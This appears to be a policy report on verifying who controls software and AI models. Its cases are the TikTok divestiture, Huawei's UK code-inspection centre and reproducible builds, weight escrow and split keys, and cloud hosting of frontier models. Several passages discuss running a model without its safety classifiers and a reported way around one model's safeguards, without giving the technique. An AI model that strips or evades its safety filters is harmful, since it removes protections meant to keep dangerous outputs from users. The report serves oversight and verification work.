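The reasons President Trump gave in his order of 25 September 2025, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, mostly concerned ownership and governance. Americans would own and control most of the venture, ByteDance would hold less than 20%, and a new board would run the company under rules to protect data and national security. He also addressed the second condition. *Procedural Motions*, a court filing by Tan, Reid and Doe that challenges the deal, quotes him as finding that the venture would control "the operation of the algorithms and code" and that the sale precluded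 any operational relationship. The order also provided for the venture's security partners to retrain and monitor the algorithm, according to *TikTok Divestiture Plan Questioned on Licensing of Algorithms*, a reposted Reuters report.

The emphasis on operation suggests that a licence might fit the statute if ByteDance owned the algorithm and the venture alone ran it. That reading is plausible if ByteDance supplied the code once and then had no further role. It is harder to defend if ByteDance's engineers still maintain the code, because the statute bars "any cooperation".

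The President made his finding three months before the parties signed binding agreements and four months before the venture existed. The finding was to take effect once the parties had carried out the deal. He was therefore judging a plan, and nobody could yet have inspected the retrained algorithm or the new company's access controls.

### Tan v. Trump

Two software engineers, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, challenged the deal in the D.C. Circuit on 5 March 2026. They own shares in Alphabet and Meta, whose video services compete with TikTok. A former employee of one of ByteDance's American companies, using the name John Doe, asked to join them later that month. They want the government to withdraw its approval and investigate whether the companies are breaking the law.

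Part of Tan and colleagues' case can be judged without inside knowledge. They argue that a licence for the algorithm is an operational relationship on its face, and that TikTok's continuing control of advertising and e-commerce and Shou Chew's seat on the board are too. The venture announced TikTok's control and Chew's seat, so the dispute over them is about what the statute means.

Doe's allegations concern daily operations and are harder for outsiders to check. According to the petition, the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app and relies on ByteDance's. It also uses ByteDance's legal and personnel staff and its internal software for tasks such as collaboration and expenses. Doe alleges that the venture's data scientists, many of them new, work with ByteDance employees, some in China, to write searches of American user data, and that they often send those employees the results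 for testing and debugging.

If this is accurate, the venture's assurances have a gap. The venture told the White House that it prohibited ByteDance's staff and systems from "directly accessing or retrieving" protected data. An American employee who runs a search and emails the totals to Beijing would not obviously break that rule. The petition mostly describes aggregated data, which is less sensitive than individual records, but figures on what large numbers of Americans watch would still help anyone tuning a recommendation engine.

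The petitioners quote TikTok to support their claim about engineers. In its 2024 challenge to the law, TikTok told the same court that moving code development to a new owner would be "impossible as a technological matter" and that new engineers would need years to learn the code. TikTok was arguing against a forced sale, so it had good reason to stress the difficulty. Still, the venture took over only 20 months later and has not publicly explained how it overcame the obstacle. Nikolas Behar, a cybersecurity expert at the University of San Diego, told PolitiFact that the code was "still made in China" while Oracle hosted the service in the United States.

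The petition's other technical evidence comes from the app stores. Apple and Google listed a ByteDance subsidiary, TikTok Pte. Ltd., as the publisher of the American app, and the app's identification number in Apple's store matched the one in Russia, Iraq and several other countries. The petitioners conclude that there is no separate American app. Anyone can check those listings, which makes them better evidence than most of what either side offers, but they cover only the app on the phone, and the recommendation engine runs on servers. Users in two countries could have the same app but get videos recommended by models with different weights. The listings do give reason to ask who prepares and submits updates to the American app, a job that the 2022 draft would have kept away from ByteDance.

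Doe is knowledgeable, but he also has a grievance because he lost his job and, he says, the low sale price reduced the value of his ByteDance shares. A court would need to test his account against documents or other witnesses.

The government told the court that it would seek dismissal. The petitioners must first show that the deal harmed them in a way a court can remedy, and their evidence includes a 0.7% fall in Alphabet's share price the day after the venture was announced. If they fail, the judges will have no reason to examine who maintains the algorithm.

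### TikTok on government phones

A separate 2022 law banned TikTok from federal devices. It covers TikTok and any successor "developed or provided by" ByteDance or "an entity owned by" ByteDance. Unlike the 2024 law, it makes no exception for a qualified divestiture. The White House asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether the ban still applied.

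In February 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that whether the No TikTok on Government Devices Act still applied to TikTok depended on the facts. On 6 March, the venture's general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, sent the White House a letter describing its safeguards. Four days later, the Office advised that, based on the letter, the risk had gone. It set out its reasoning in July in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026).

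They first interpreted the ban as applying only to a TikTok with the ownership that had worried Congress. They reasoned that ByteDance did not "provide" the new version, because an independent venture did. In their view, ByteDance had not "developed" it either, because the venture was retraining, testing and updating the algorithm, the app's "most critical software component". The remaining question was whether ByteDance owns a company in which it holds a 19.9% stake.

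The lawyers decided that "owned" meant holding a controlling stake. They argued that people would not normally call a small shareholder in Meta its owner, that the 2024 law allows foreign stakes below 20%, and that a shareholder without control could not override the board's rules against disclosing data. They acknowledged the counterargument that Congress knew how to write an exception for divested companies and had left it out of the 2022 law, but they thought comparing the two laws could support either side.

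In *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, a critical article on the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) replied that on a plain reading the app remains banned. He had also dismissed the original fears about TikTok as a moral panic, and pointed out that users never had to switch to a new app.

The argument about who developed the app is weaker than the one about ownership. Retraining changes an engine's weights, but the lawyers concluded from it that the "codebase" was no longer ByteDance's. That would follow only if the venture had also rewritten much of the code, which the passages they quote from Tirol's letter do not establish. The opinion's summary goes further and states that the venture "revised" the algorithm, but the letter describes work still in progress. The lawyers do not discuss the licence.

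The Office of Legal Counsel accepted that its reading of "owned" could come into question if the facts turned out differently, but it relied on Tirol's letter for those facts. The opinion describes no government inspection of the code, the weights or the flow of data. It mentions outside experts who audit and certify the venture's privacy and cybersecurity programme. The venture's founding statement lists the standards for that programme, which include ISO 27001 and two NIST frameworks. These standards cover how an organisation protects its systems and data, and a company could meet all of them while running an algorithm that favoured one side of a political dispute.

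On 10 August 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its instructions for enforcing the ban. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) cites the Justice Department's opinion, states that the law no longer covers TikTok, and leaves agencies free to allow or forbid the app on government devices. The three-sentence memo adds no evidence of its own, so the Justice Department's opinion and the withdrawal both rest on ownership and on what the venture's lawyer told the White House, without technical verification by the government.

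### Control after the sale

The new ownership changed who has authority. Under Project Texas, the American operator would have been a ByteDance subsidiary with contractual protection from its parent. The venture's board can refuse a ByteDance update on its own authority, and ByteDance doesn't have the votes to overrule it. Oracle's custody of the machines should also prevent ByteDance from altering the running model's weights remotely, if the access controls work as the venture describes.

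The value of that right to refuse depends on whether the venture can run the app without ByteDance. If it has its own engineers and a permanent copy of the code, it could reject an update and keep the app running. If it relies on ByteDance for maintenance, repeated refusals would leave it with an ageing app and unrepaired security flaws. The sale gave the venture the power to decide what runs on the American service, but the published evidence doesn't show whether it could exercise that power for long, or how much of the algorithm's behaviour ByteDance still determines through the code.

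Markey's questions to the venture are a fair guide to what the public doesn't know. Besides the licence, he asked whether anyone had finished reviewing the original code, how long reviews of updates take, who trains each model and what data returns to ByteDance. In a companion letter, he asked Oracle whether its employees would read any source code or only confirm that the venture had read it. He wrote that Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing.

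Answers would help, but they would still be the companies' own descriptions. To verify them, an outsider would need records that someone independent could check, such as fingerprints matching the reviewed code to the program in use, logs linking each set of weights to its training data, and the reviewers' findings. The venture promised "transparency reporting" in its founding statement. Four months later, according to Markey, it had released little further information about code review or retraining.

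The government's power to intervene is also unclear. The venture's founding statement mentions nothing like the kill switch in the 2022 draft. The 2024 law still allows penalties of up to $5,000 per American user against companies that distribute or maintain a banned app. But to seek them over the venture's dealings with ByteDance, the Attorney General would have to argue that the President was wrong to approve the sale.

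## Source-code inspection of Huawei and other foreign suppliers

Britain has inspected code from the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei since 2010, at a centre that Huawei pays for. Unlike the plan for TikTok, this arrangement went into full operation, and its overseers published annual reports. For most of the first decade, the inspectors could not show that the programs running in British networks came from the code they had read.

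Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and it later supplied most of the other large phone and broadband companies. Huawei owned the software, and the telecoms companies were both operators and hosts because they ran the equipment themselves. The verifier was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government.

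### Paid for by Huawei, vetted by the state

According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned the centre, fully funded it and employed its staff. Recruits had to be UK nationals and pass Developed Vetting, the clearance required for the British intelligence services. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sponsored the vetting, and the centre's director at the time had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 in 2019.

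A government review in 2013 concluded that housing the inspectors inside Huawei was the best way to keep complete access to its products, code and engineers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had asked for that review and wanted GCHQ more closely involved, so in 2014 the government set up an Oversight Board. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it and a Huawei executive was his deputy. The other members came from government departments, telecoms companies and Huawei. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

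The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and never reported a major concern, but it did find some weak points. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2016 that the chief executive of Huawei UK set the bonus of the centre's director. The auditors thought this could be used to influence the director, and the Board accepted that risk. For about four and a half months in 2015, GCHQ's security arm could not receive the centre's evaluation reports electronically because an encryption key had expired.

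The audits did not assess the quality of the technical work. The Board's reports are better evidence that Huawei's funding did not lead to leniency, because the members, including Huawei's executives, all agreed on some very damaging findings about the company.

### What the inspectors did and what the Board concluded

The centre carried out two kinds of inspection. In a product evaluation, inspectors tested one piece of equipment in isolation, mostly with automated tools that probed its connections and scanned its code. In a solution evaluation, which was slower and more adversarial, they recreated part of a telecoms company's network, using its real settings where possible, and concentrated on the areas that seemed most at risk. They completed 39 product evaluations and three solution evaluations in 2018.

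The centre normally sent its findings to the government, the affected telecoms companies and Huawei at the same time. The telecoms companies then decided what to do, and the centre could not veto a product. One company deployed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation. When the Board next reported, the company had still not moved to a version that the centre could evaluate.

The Board concluded in 2015, in its *2016 Annual Report* and again in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the centre had met its obligations to provide assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered only "limited assurance", mainly because the inspectors could not trace running programs back to their source code and because Huawei was using outside software that would lose its supplier's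 support while the equipment was still in service.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* kept the assurance at that level and described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. The *Annual Report 2020* came to much the same conclusion. The *Annual Report 2021* praised Huawei's progress on particular faults but found no overall improvement in the quality of its software during 2020.

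### Why the same code can produce different programs

Inspectors check that a binary (the compiled program) came from the code they have read by compiling that code themselves and comparing the result with the binary in the network. The two files can differ without any tampering, and Huawei's products had almost every possible cause of such differences.

The inspectors may have the wrong source code even if its version number is right. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that some of Huawei's components had the same version number but significantly different contents.

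Even with the right source, different versions of a compiler can translate the same line into different instructions. Some of Huawei's tools were also non-deterministic, so two successive runs on the same source could produce different files. Build settings also affect the binary by determining, for example, whether the compiler optimises for speed or small size and which features it includes. Some of Huawei's tools changed how they optimised code according to values stored on the build machine, which an inspector reading the source would not see. Many build processes also write the date or a folder name into the binary.

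Third-party components also complicate inspection. In one version of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, inspectors found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. An inspector who had read one copy could not assume that the finished program used it. If an outside supplier provides a library only as a binary, the inspector has no source to compile.

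Finally, the build machine may contain files left over from earlier builds, which a new build can pick up by accident. Huawei built its software on virtual machines (simulated computers), many of which still held old source code and other leftovers. The inspectors could not easily recreate many of these environments.

Suppose an inspector compiles a product's source code and finds that the result differs from the supplier's binary in 40,000 places. Dates and compiler settings might account for nearly all the differences, but a malicious change could need only a few, so someone would have to explain every one.

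A reproducible build prevents harmless differences between compiled copies of the same program. The developer records the exact source, compiler, settings and libraries, starts from a clean machine, processes the files in a fixed order and keeps dates and folder names out of the result. An inspector who follows the same steps should get an identical file with an identical hash. The inspector must then compare that hash with one taken from the program on the working equipment, because a match between two copies in an office doesn't show what the equipment is running. The method also can't detect a tampered compiler if the developer and the inspector both use it, since they will both produce the same tampered program.

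HCSEC aimed for a slightly weaker standard called binary equivalence. The program it rebuilt had to be equivalent to the version Huawei released, but the two could differ in ways that were easy to explain. This is more practical for a messy product, though it leaves more to the inspectors' judgement.

A match also doesn't show whether the code is any good, as the Board pointed out. It means that what the inspectors learn from the source applies to the running program, but they can still misread the source. In the base station software, Huawei's programmers had sometimes redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which made the source look safer than the program was. The inspectors measured the problem by examining the binary for a circuit board that handled untrusted traffic. They found that about 11% of its direct calls to memory-copying functions went to unsafe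 versions.

### Eight builds in eight years

The Board's reports from 2018 to 2021 give a fairly full history of the attempt to match Huawei's source code to its programs:

| Year | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2011 | HCSEC's first attempt fails because Huawei's headquarters has supplied only part of the source code |
| 2016 | Huawei promises full code and build environments, and binary equivalence for all products |
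| 2017 | Huawei resends the code; one of four pilot products can be rebuilt |
| 2018 | No British operator can deploy that version; checks on the other three pilots remain unfinished |
| 2019 | HCSEC verifies eight product builds |
| 2020 | Eight builds meet the standard; Huawei promises it for all official releases sold to British operators from December |

The code was incomplete because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting and sending only the parts related to features British companies had bought. The inspectors could not assess the rest, and when Huawei sent the code again, every new package contained more of it. When the Board reached its reassuring conclusions of 2015 to 2017, the inspectors therefore had incomplete code and no reliable way to connect it to the equipment in use. Those conclusions were about whether the centre had done its job, but readers could easily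 have taken them for a stronger statement about Huawei's software.

Good record-keeping would have made much of this work unnecessary. In 2010, British officials first demanded proper configuration management, which means keeping track of exactly which files and tools go into each product. A 2016 HCSEC report described many of the remaining faults, and Huawei rejected its findings. By early 2019, the centre and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that now supervised it, doubted whether the matching programme was worth continuing and thought Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch.

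The eight verified builds of 2019 gave confidence that the inspectors had examined those products as deployed. But the HCSEC Oversight Board called binary equivalence a "bespoke project" that Huawei carried out for Britain, when it should have been a routine result of building the software. The centre completed 42 product evaluations that year, so the verified builds probably covered only a small part of the equipment. Variation between customers added to the work, because four telecoms companies were using five versions of the same 5G base station and the inspectors had to analyse each version.

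### What inspection achieved

The main evidence for the centre's value is what it found. In 2015 it discovered three problems that required intervention in live networks. In 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, many of them serious and many basic, such as default passwords. In 2019 it found critical flaws in broadband equipment that users' traffic could reach, and the telecoms companies had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to contain the risk. That year the centre also withheld the full details of a flaw of national significance from Huawei while British networks prepared, which an ordinary department of the company could hardly have done.

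Many of these findings led to fixes. A later version of the base station software had six full copies of OpenSSL instead of 70, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Huawei fixed the critical broadband flaws, but in doing so added a command that switched off other protective checks. By the end of 2020 it had dealt with every vulnerability the centre reported that year.

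Inspection also gave the government evidence that Huawei's assurances could not have provided. A 2013 Huawei security paper described the company's central system for managing outside code over its lifetime. When the Board met in Shanghai in 2018, British officials asked engineers to search the company's live development database, and found that Huawei's products could use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some unsupported. The NCSC argued that such discoveries showed the arrangement was working properly. It also said it could offer even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood.

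In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019), Huawei correctly noted that the level of assurance had hardly changed and that the NCSC did not blame the defects on Chinese state interference. But the NCSC also wrote that a range of attackers could exploit the flaws. A state that wanted access to a network would have little need for a secret back door if it could already get in through ordinary mistakes.

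The case against inspection is that it gave Britain little power to fix the problems it found. In late 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, and the Board repeatedly complained that it had not seen a credible plan. Repairs to installed equipment were also slow. Huawei and its customers had updated or replaced only 17% of the circuit boards that relied on an outdated operating system by the end of 2019, and they dealt with another 35% during 2020.

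The centre's place inside Huawei also caused practical problems. When the United States put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist in 2019, the restrictions also covered the centre, and its inspectors had difficulty obtaining some of their tools. Huawei and the NCSC had to move the centre into a separate Huawei-owned company in November 2020.

American sanctions changed British policy more directly than any inspection finding did. The sanctions forced Huawei to replace American components, and the HCSEC Oversight Board explained in 2021 that the NCSC feared it could no longer give sufficient assurance about some of the redesigned products. In July 2020 the NCSC advised telecoms companies to stop buying those products, and ministers announced that Huawei would have to leave Britain's 5G networks. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* sets out the legal direction, which banned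 new Huawei equipment from 5G networks and required companies to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. Officials acted because they expected to lose the ability to check the equipment, and they did not announce that they had found a back door.

TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the responsible department has since replaced the Board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

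### Kaspersky and Microsoft

Other suppliers let governments see their code on narrower terms. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018. Government agencies and business customers can read source code there, along with software updates and the rules the product uses to recognise malicious files. Kaspersky also offers to let visitors compile the software and compare the result with the version it distributes, a step that HCSEC struggled with. A match covers only the version compared, and antivirus software constantly receives new detection rules. The United States still banned sales of Kaspersky's products in 2024 because of the Russian government's power over the company.

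Microsoft's Government Security Program, which began in 2003, gives participating governments access to source code for Windows and other products, either online or at secure sites. Microsoft presents the program mainly as a way to read and analyse code. Reading the code can uncover flaws, but unless a government also compiles it and compares the result with the Windows on its computers, it has to trust Microsoft that its copy was built from the code it inspected.

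### How far the lesson carries to AI

An inspector would learn much less from an AI model's code than from the code in Huawei's base stations. Programmers wrote the base stations' instructions, so a careful reader could find the line that mishandled a message. Programmers don't write a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. The inference code, which runs the model by combining those numbers with a user's words, gives almost no indication of which requests the model will refuse, because a safe model and a dangerous one could use exactly the same code.

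Establishing which files the inspector examined should be easier, though. Weights need no compiler, so an auditor can hash the weight file directly. The inference code must be compiled, but it is far smaller than the software of a phone network, and a developer could make its build reproducible. Third-party components would be the hardest part, because some libraries that AI models depend on are available from chip makers only as binaries, which an inspector can hash but cannot rebuild from source.

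Operators often convert or compress weights before using them, which changes the hash. An inspector could check this step as they would check compiling, by repeating it, if the operator documented the conversion and it gives the same result every time.

Model weights have no practical equivalent of a reproducible build. Their nearest counterpart to source code is the training data and the training program. Repeating the training of a large model would be extremely expensive, and tiny differences in the order of calculations would usually produce different weights. An auditor can use a hash to identify the weights it tested, but not to show that they came from the data the company declared.

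The British inspectors could also get a copy of the installed program for comparison from Huawei's customers, who had the equipment in their own networks. Most verifiers of AI models lack this advantage. When an AI company runs its model on machines it controls, its customers have no copy to supply.

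## Weights held or hosted by someone other than the owner

A company can let its model's weights leave its machines in several ways. An escrow agent can store a copy without running it, a cloud company can run the model as a service, or a customer can run an encrypted copy on its own hardware. In each case, someone other than the owner has a file that an inspector could in principle examine. How much that helps depends on who can read the file and whether it is the one used to answer users.

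### How software escrow works

A business that relies on another company's software usually has only the compiled program, which it can run but not easily repair, so it depends on the supplier for fixes. Software escrow is a three-party contract under which a neutral agent holds the source code in case the supplier fails.

*What is software escrow*, a guide by the escrow agent Escode, describes how software escrow works. The supplier updates the deposit to match the version in live use and lists its third-party components. The agent checks that the code is complete, contains no malware and compiles into a working application. Customers need that check because they typically open the deposit after the supplier has gone out of business and can no longer send a missing file.

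Much of the contract deals with releasing the code. Ezel's *Source Code Escrow Agreement*, a template for New York, has separate sections on the events that trigger a release, disputes over it, and what the customer may do with the code afterwards. Another section covers section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a customer keep its licence when a bankrupt supplier abandons the contract. Without that protection, the bankruptcy that triggered the release could also end the customer's right to use the code.

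### What changes when the deposit is a model

In one way, weights are an easier deposit than source code, because they need no compiling. The agent can load them and see whether the model answers. But to reproduce the service, a customer would also need the inference code, the system prompt, the filters, the settings and enough suitable chips. The 70-billion-parameter model imagined earlier needs 140 GB of memory just to hold its weights.

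A leak or a careless release would also do more harm, because weights are close to a finished product and whoever receives them can run them without the owner's filters. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Claude Fable 5 without its safety classifiers, the smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and limited Mythos 5 to a small group. If an escrow agent released Fable 5's weights, the customer could leave out the classifiers and have something close to Mythos 5. Insolvency, a sensible trigger for releasing accounting software, is therefore a poor trigger for releasing a model that its owner thought too dangerous to sell to everyone without filters.

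At least one escrow firm, Codekeeper, already sells a service for AI. Its *What is AI escrow* describes the usual three-party contract, with a deposit that can include weights, training data and prompt libraries. It recommends more careful drafting because standard agreements don't typically cover these assets. To verify a deposit, the firm rebuilds the system in an isolated test environment and checks that the models load correctly, according to its *AI Escrow*. A separate page, *AI escrow*, promises daily updates to the deposit and monthly checks. Customers receive the deposit if the supplier becomes insolvent, stops supporting the product or seriously breaches the contract, and can then redeploy it "on the same model or a different one".

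Much of the service seems to be for companies that build products on someone else's model, since it includes the option of a different model. These companies can deposit their prompts and workflows, but they usually have no copy of the weights to deposit. Few frontier developers, if any, have publicly put their own weights in escrow, so the public evidence is mostly sellers' descriptions.

Cloud engineers also use "escrow" more loosely, to mean isolation rather than a deposit that a neutral agent releases. Earlier AWS documentation, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, described an "escrow account" for each developer to upload its models. sysdesign-wiki's *Escrow VPC for LLM serving*, which draws on a 2026 article by the messaging company Slack, applies the term to a sealed cloud environment. The environment runs the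 developer's weights for a customer without letting the customer read them or the developer see the customer's data.

### Continuity, comparison and shared custody

Commercial escrow is mainly for continuity. The customer wants a complete, working copy, and it matters little if that copy is a week older than the version in use.

A regulator might instead want a reference copy to compare with the model that users reach. A copy that is even a week out of date could be useless for this. Suppose a company deposits version A, an auditor tests it, and the escrow agent confirms that it loads and runs. If the company then serves version B, both reports are still accurate about version A, but they don't apply to the model users get. Daily updates don't solve the problem, because the company chooses what to upload.

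The deposit is evidence about the service only if something links the two. The host could hash the file it loads, the hardware could attest to it, or the verifier could compare the answers of the deposited and running models. A verifier who can get a trustworthy hash of the running weights hardly needs the deposit, since they could compare that hash with the one in the auditor's report. The full copy is more useful when the verifier sees only the running model's answers and needs something to compare them with. It also lets an auditor test an old version for a danger nobody knew about at the time.

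Even a perfect match covers only the weights. If AWS's description is literally correct, a single reference copy would match both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though they differ in the filters a safety regulator would care about.

Shared custody has the more ambitious aim of stopping any one party from running the model alone. The owner encrypts the weights, and several parties each hold a share of the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. The line has a random slope and crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and each holder gets a different point on the line.

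A toy example can use arithmetic that wraps round at 101, much as a clock's hours wrap round at 12. Let the key be 42 and the random slope 30, so that the line is

f(x) = 42 + 30x (mod 101).

The owner receives f(1) = 72. The regulator receives f(2), which is 102 and wraps round to 1. The escrow agent receives f(3), which is 132 and wraps round to 31. Together, the owner and the regulator can find the slope by subtracting their values, which gives 1 − 72 = −71 and wraps round to 30. Going back one step from f(1) then gives the key, 72 − 30 = 42. The other two pairs can do the same. The agent alone knows only that the line passes through 31 at x = 3, and exactly one slope fits each possible key from 0 to 100, so a single share reveals nothing about the key. The same method works for a real 256-bit key, which has up to 78 digits.

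Under this rule, no holder can unlock the weights alone or stop the others from unlocking them, so the owner and the agent could run the model over the regulator's objection. A regulator that wants a veto needs a rule that requires its share every time, but if that share were lost, the encrypted copy would be useless.

The bigger weakness is that the split key locks only one copy. The owner trained the model and could run any unencrypted copy left on its servers without anyone else's consent. A regulator can't easily confirm that the owner deleted all of those copies. Whoever generates the key also sees the whole key before splitting it, and when two holders combine their shares, they recreate it on a machine whose controller might keep it. Public examples of a frontier model jointly locked this way are as scarce as examples of one in escrow.

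### Amazon and Microsoft as hosts

Cloud companies now host other companies' frontier weights at commercial scale. AWS sells the outputs of many developers' models through Amazon Bedrock. It keeps a separate deployment account for each developer, and developers cannot enter these accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS therefore runs Anthropic's models after Anthropic delivers them. AWS also sells Fable 5 through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, so two customers using the same model on AWS may have different operators.

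AWS has also restricted its own staff's access to Mantle, the newer engine that runs models on Bedrock. According to *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, by AWS engineer Anthony Liguori, AWS left out the tools that would let employees sign in to Mantle's machines. The system verifies a signature on every update to the inference software before deploying it. The components that handle weights also produce signed hardware measurements of their software.

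Liguori explicitly promises that nobody at AWS or the developer can see customers' prompts and answers. He makes no equally direct promise about weights, although employees who cannot sign in to a machine have no ordinary way to copy files from it. He describes how AWS uses the measurements, but not how a customer or regulator could check them, so outsiders mostly have to trust AWS.

The promise about prompts now has an exception. For Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review anything that automated filters flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS does not share this data with the developer, and some customers are exempt until the end of 2026. The policy appears to come from the owner, Anthropic, which has made Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model" with rules on data retention and safety review that apply wherever customers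 buy it (AWS, 2026). An owner can evidently influence how a host runs its service without access to the host's machines.

According to Microsoft's *Data privacy*, Microsoft similarly runs OpenAI's models in its own Azure cloud, where they do not interact with ChatGPT or any other service that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI does not receive customers' prompts. *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, also from Microsoft, adds that there are no runtime connections to developers and no access "to or from the model provider, including close partners like OpenAI". If so, OpenAI could not secretly alter a model on Azure, because Microsoft would have to load the new version. Neither document identifies who at Microsoft can access the weights or who approves updates.

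Microsoft adds its own filters and abuse monitoring to the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. The same model therefore has a different serving stack on Azure than in ChatGPT, and an audit of one stack would not automatically apply to the other.

A host can also inspect what it receives. Microsoft scans its most prominent models before release for malware, back doors and signs of tampering. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, its experts also examined the source code and attacked the system as an adversary would. Microsoft concedes that no scan can detect everything, and advises customers to decide whether to trust a model mainly by whether they trust its developer. Customers can check few things themselves. Those with permission to turn off the storage of their prompts for abuse monitoring can look up a setting that confirms storage is off, but the setting comes from Microsoft's own records.

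AWS and Microsoft load the model files, so they are well placed to identify which weights are running. But their published assurances are mostly about customers' data and developers' secrets, not about confirming a model's identity to an auditor.

### Who can switch a hosted model off

A practical test came on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, with an export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The copy of Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock also went down. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, found it working again on 1 July.

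Anthropic wrote that it had suspended access and would restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform. But AWS says Anthropic cannot enter the accounts where Bedrock's models run, so AWS presumably carried out the suspension there. The episode is good evidence that an owner under government orders can get its model withdrawn from several hosts at once. It doesn't help much in judging whether a host could refuse, because the export controls presumably bound the hosts too.

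The order came about partly because Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and the government learned of the report. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same software flaws, but it still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by its security chief Amy Herzog, confirms that this also happens on Bedrock. The service kept its name throughout, and quite possibly its weights. A reference copy deposited on launch day might therefore still have matched in July, but the match would not have revealed the new filter or that another model was answering some requests.

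AWS can also suspend a customer's access to any model if the customer breaks its terms. It publishes retirement dates for models too, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a listing for its European cloud, puts the model's end of life no earlier than June 2027. That date covers only planned retirement, so it could not protect customers from a 19-day interruption imposed by law.

Anthropic seems to have less power over Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, since it has told the courts that it cannot see into or control the model there. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* reports that AWS is the cloud provider in that case too. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it could have a model withdrawn from AWS's commercial customers but not from the Pentagon, because of the terms and design of each deployment rather than who owns the machines.

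In the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), the judge ruled for Anthropic and found the government's conduct inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Officials had kept pursuing a contract immediately after acting against the company, and the government was still discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive settings.

### NVIDIA's design for encrypted weights on a customer's machines

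The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a detailed design for running a secret model on hardware that the customer controls. The design is meant to protect both the developer's weights and the customer's data, and it needs hardware of the kind NVIDIA sells. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design compares it with the two usual choices, online services and open weights. An online service protects the weights, but customers have to send it their data. With open weights, customers can keep their data on their own hardware, but the developer can't keep the model secret.

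The owner builds a guest image, a packaged virtual machine that contains the inference server and startup code, with remote login disabled. It encrypts the weights and places the key in a key manager on the customer's premises, along with a policy on when to release it. The customer's technicians launch the image. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the hardware then attests to what it loaded, and the key manager releases the key only if the evidence matches the owner's policy. Once the key is released, the weights are decrypted inside protected memory and the model starts taking requests.

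NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party a job and a limit:

| Party | Trusted for | Must never have |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the model | Defining the approved software | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or operating logs |
| Customer | Deciding what data goes in and what the logs keep | Readable weights, model keys or the model's internals |
| Host (NVIDIA's "platform operator") | Keeping the machines available and launching the image correctly | Readable weights, model keys or the contents of memory in use |
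| Supplier of the isolation software | Sound isolation, accurate measurements and patches | Working model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Application developer | The application's behaviour, permissions and logging | Readable weights or model keys |
| Key-release authority | Applying the release policy and keeping an audit record | Control of the host or the virtual machine, by default |
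| End user | Sending only authorised inputs | The model's internals or administrative control |

The host has more physical control than any other party but can see the least. Its staff can see whether the service is healthy, how busy the chips are and why a launch failed, but not prompts, answers or weights. In an emergency, they can restart or replace the virtual machine without gaining access to the key. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says that if this work alters a measured component, the key manager withholds the key until someone reviews and approves the change. The design does not cover physical attacks or side channels (information leaked through, for example, timing or power use), which are significant omissions when the machines are in the customer's building.

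The owner never sees the customer's data in normal operation, but the customer has to trust the owner's software. NVIDIA states that the design does not protect against a malicious guest image from the owner or vulnerable inference code inside it. The customer's main defence is its control over which network connections may leave the machine. NVIDIA also notes that the most sensitive deployments may still need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds.

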